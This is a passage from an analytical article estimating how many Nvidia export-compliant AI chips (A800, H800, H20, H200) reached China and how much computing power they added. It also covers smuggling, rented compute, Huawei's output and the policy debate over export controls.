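Counting the reported orders as deliveries would overstate H20 sales in early 2025 by about a million chips. The sales Nvidia says it lost over two quarters amount to about 920,000 chips, more than 60 percent of the total number of H20s that Epoch AI estimates it sold. If buyers were stocking up, some of those lost sales would probably have replaced later purchases.

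Nvidia's other business in China continued. The company billed $2.8 billion to customers there in the quarter to July 2025, none of it for H20s, compared with $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune.

### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule allowing case-by-case review of licence applications, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

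The US government collects the money as an import tariff. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chips in Taiwan, and the licence requires an inspection in the United States before they go to China, so the tariff is due when they enter the United States. The tariff gave the payment a legal form that the proposed 15 percent payment had lacked.

Beijing again limited the trade. In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that China was approving imports individually. The US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, which Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) puts at no more than about $900 million. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends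 Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports that Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of that fiscal year and said Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the chips its licences covered.

Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, a figure that covers all licensed Hopper data-centre products. This was still only about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

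Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The storage figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia earned at most $3.3 billion from these sales in the two quarters, which would pay for no more than 290,000 chips even at the H20's price of $11,400, and the H200 is much more powerful. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the reported number is too high.

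Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he defended licensed sales to China, arguing that restrictions would give Huawei a protected home market. EconoTimes' report on the remarks mentions no plan to resume shipments.

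## What the chips added to China's computing power

The A800, H800 and H20 differ so much in speed that the number of chips, 1.7 million on Epoch AI's central estimate, is a poor measure of the computing power China gained. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips.

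### Calculation speed and memory bandwidth give different answers

The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so it counts as one H100. The A800 counts as 0.32 (624 ÷ 1,979) and the H20 as 0.15 (296 ÷ 1,979). The table applies these ratios to the central sales estimates, as ChinaTalk does, and then does the same using memory bandwidth instead of calculation speed.

| Chip | Estimated number sold | H100s' worth by calculation speed | H100s' worth by memory bandwidth |
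|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | 1.8 million |
| Total | 1.7 million | 378,000 | 2.0 million |

Measured by calculation speed, the 116,000 H800s supplied half as much computing power as the 1.5 million H20s. Given the ranges in the sales estimates, all three chips together supplied between about 300,000 and 480,000 H100e. Even the high end is under 3 percent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide.

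The H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100. Measured by bandwidth, the H20s were equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the first estimate.

Calculation speed is the better measure of a chip for training and for processing prompts, while memory bandwidth is usually better for generating text. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has designed separate versions of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, for these different kinds of work. Epoch AI describes one version for processing prompts, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and another for work that depends on memory, with 4 terabytes per second.

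How much the chips appear to have cost also depends on the measure. At Epoch AI's average prices, Chinese buyers paid about $30,000 per H100e for H800s and about $80,000 for H20s, which made the H20 expensive for training. It was cheap for inference, however, because it cost only about $10,000 per H100's worth of memory bandwidth.

Neither measure predicts exactly how much work a chip will do. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance, listed in its *AI chips*, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index to compare growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) with growth in its 8-bit computing power, which was only 2.6-fold. The totals below are in H100e, so they probably understate the H20's contribution to inference.

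### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk's 2026 count of China's AI chips came to about 2.8 million H100e. It has four parts:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Computing rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
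| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The three export-compliant chips, the A800, H800 and H20, make up most of the legal purchases. The rest are mainly A100s bought before the 2022 controls, plus a small number of AMD chips. The three export-compliant chips account for about 13 percent of the total, or 21 percent without the rented computing.

Rented computing, meaning chips in foreign data centres (especially in Southeast Asia) that Chinese companies use over the internet, is the largest item and the least certain. In training, the heaviest traffic runs between chips in the same data centre, so distance from China does not slow it. ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips are much use for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that objection seems weak for this reason.

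Renting chips was generally legal as long as neither their owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, mentioned in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), so the rented part of the total may change.

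ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on demand, by Nick Corvino, who did not see the supply figure until he had finished. Corvino's calculation for ChinaTalk starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do:

- Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running continuously.
- Inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
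- Training needs another 128,000 or so, for a minimum of about 558,000.
- About 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million.

Varying the last percentage from 30 down to 10 gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. The central estimate matches the supply count almost exactly, but the calculation appears to allow for idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, yet he applies it to a minimum that already includes idle chips. His figures imply an average of about 271,000 H100e running over the year, including for training. Dividing that by 20 percent gives only about 1.4 million. The demand estimate therefore supports the supply count only weakly.

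### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips provided 660,000 H100e of computing power by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips sent in 2025 were from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation. Its central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, about a quarter of the number of export-compliant chips but with 1.7 times their total computing power.

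Only just under 300,000 H100e of this estimate is based on specific allegations. About 111,000 of that comes from roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it checked the stock of one customer, Megaspeed. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

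Trade statistics provide a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. For another reported case, Epoch AI equates $1 billion with 44,000 H100e. At that ratio, $3 billion would be about 130,000 H100e, a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power ended up in China. Converting that figure to H100e would require knowing the mix of chips and whether it includes power for cooling and other equipment.

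### China's share of the world total

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That figure includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but excludes smuggled chips and rented computing.

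ChinaTalk's figures for legal foreign purchases and Huawei chips are consistent with this, adding up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 percent of 20 million. Including chips from smaller Chinese companies, smuggled chips and rented computing raises the share to about 14 percent. The lower figure doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei data from Epoch AI.

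In October 2026, Epoch AI published newer figures that use customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips ended up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Because the October figures track location, not ownership, they do not show that China's share doubled from 5 percent in 2026.

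China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18 percent, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. Together, the two percentages imply that the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The report attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker models and to export controls.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Large

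The best-documented use of an export-compliant chip is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, which is less than 2 percent of the estimated number of H800s in China. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran without a break.

The chip-hours cover only the final training run, not the research and experiments that came before it. Corvino also suspects that Chinese companies understate their computing because a low figure makes them look efficient, so he raises DeepSeek's figure by half. Even with that increase, the run would have needed only a small part of China's H800s.

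The 2022 limits slowed only the links between chips, and DeepSeek-V3 shows that this did little to restrict training. The October 2023 rule could not affect H800s already in China, so DeepSeek's success with them a year later is not evidence that the 2023 limits failed.

The evidence that Chinese companies used H20s for training is weaker. If IFP was right that Tencent trained a model on H20s, the model was most likely Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024, when the H20 had been on sale for most of a year. But Tencent could have trained it on the chips it had stockpiled by November 2023, including H800s, or on a mixture of those and H20s.

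Training on H20s was feasible. Matching the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, less than 1 percent of the estimated number sold. At Epoch AI's average prices, the H20s would cost about $164 million and the H800s about $61 million, not counting the extra space, power and cabling the H20s would need. The 2023 limits made training with new legal chips much more expensive, but a large company could still afford it.

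### The dispute over selling to China

Nvidia mainly argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology. AI programs depend on the chip maker's software, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. Developers who switch to Huawei must adapt and test their programs again, and each one who does helps improve CANN for the next. As Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026, restrictions give Huawei a protected home market where this can happen.

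Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

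Nvidia can cite this as evidence that it has an advantage worth protecting, while its critics can cite it as evidence that the advantage survives without sales to China. The evidence so far favors the critics. Foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, make up about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's total, and most of that computing power is smuggled or rented. Many Chinese developers have therefore stayed with CUDA even though Nvidia could not legally sell them its best chips. Nvidia's argument would be stronger if the United States cut off smuggling and rentals.

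Critics argue that computing power is scarce in China and that chip sales add to the supply. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the United States would keep an important advantage in total computing power even if Chinese models became as good as American ones. Fedasiuk's *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (2026) supports exporting American computing power, but not to China.

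The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as one H100e, so three million would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. Actual sales have been far lower. Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences, though these still have as much calculating power as 267,000 H20s.

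The critics' case on the H20 depends on inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with computing power equivalent to 880,000 H100s, almost four times that of all the H20s sold. But the H20s together have about 50 percent more memory bandwidth than those Huawei chips would have, based on Epoch AI's figures for each model. The H20 could therefore have added a great deal to China's capacity for inference even if it added little to its capacity for training.

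### Did the H20 halt help Huawei?

Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power in the year to April 2026, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's exports. Huawei's share would have risen after Nvidia stopped selling even if Huawei had gained no extra orders, so the change alone doesn't show that buyers switched from Nvidia to Huawei.

Huawei also had limited room to meet extra demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and says the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits its production in 2026. Much of its output has relied on stockpiled foreign parts. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. While parts are the limit, more orders can lengthen Huawei's waiting list or raise its prices, but they can't quickly increase production.

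The halt prevented Nvidia from selling roughly 920,000 H20s. Huawei could have matched their calculating power with about 180,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, but matching their memory bandwidth would have taken about 1.15 million, more than all the Ascends it made that year. Huawei therefore could not have replaced the H20 for inference that depends on memory, regardless of demand.

The longer-term effect is harder to judge. As Nvidia argues, a protected market gives Huawei money and a reason to expand, and gives its customers a reason to improve their software. But Beijing began discouraging H20 purchases within weeks of Washington deciding to allow them again. Since then, Huawei's protection has come partly from the Chinese government, and American permission to sell would not remove that part.
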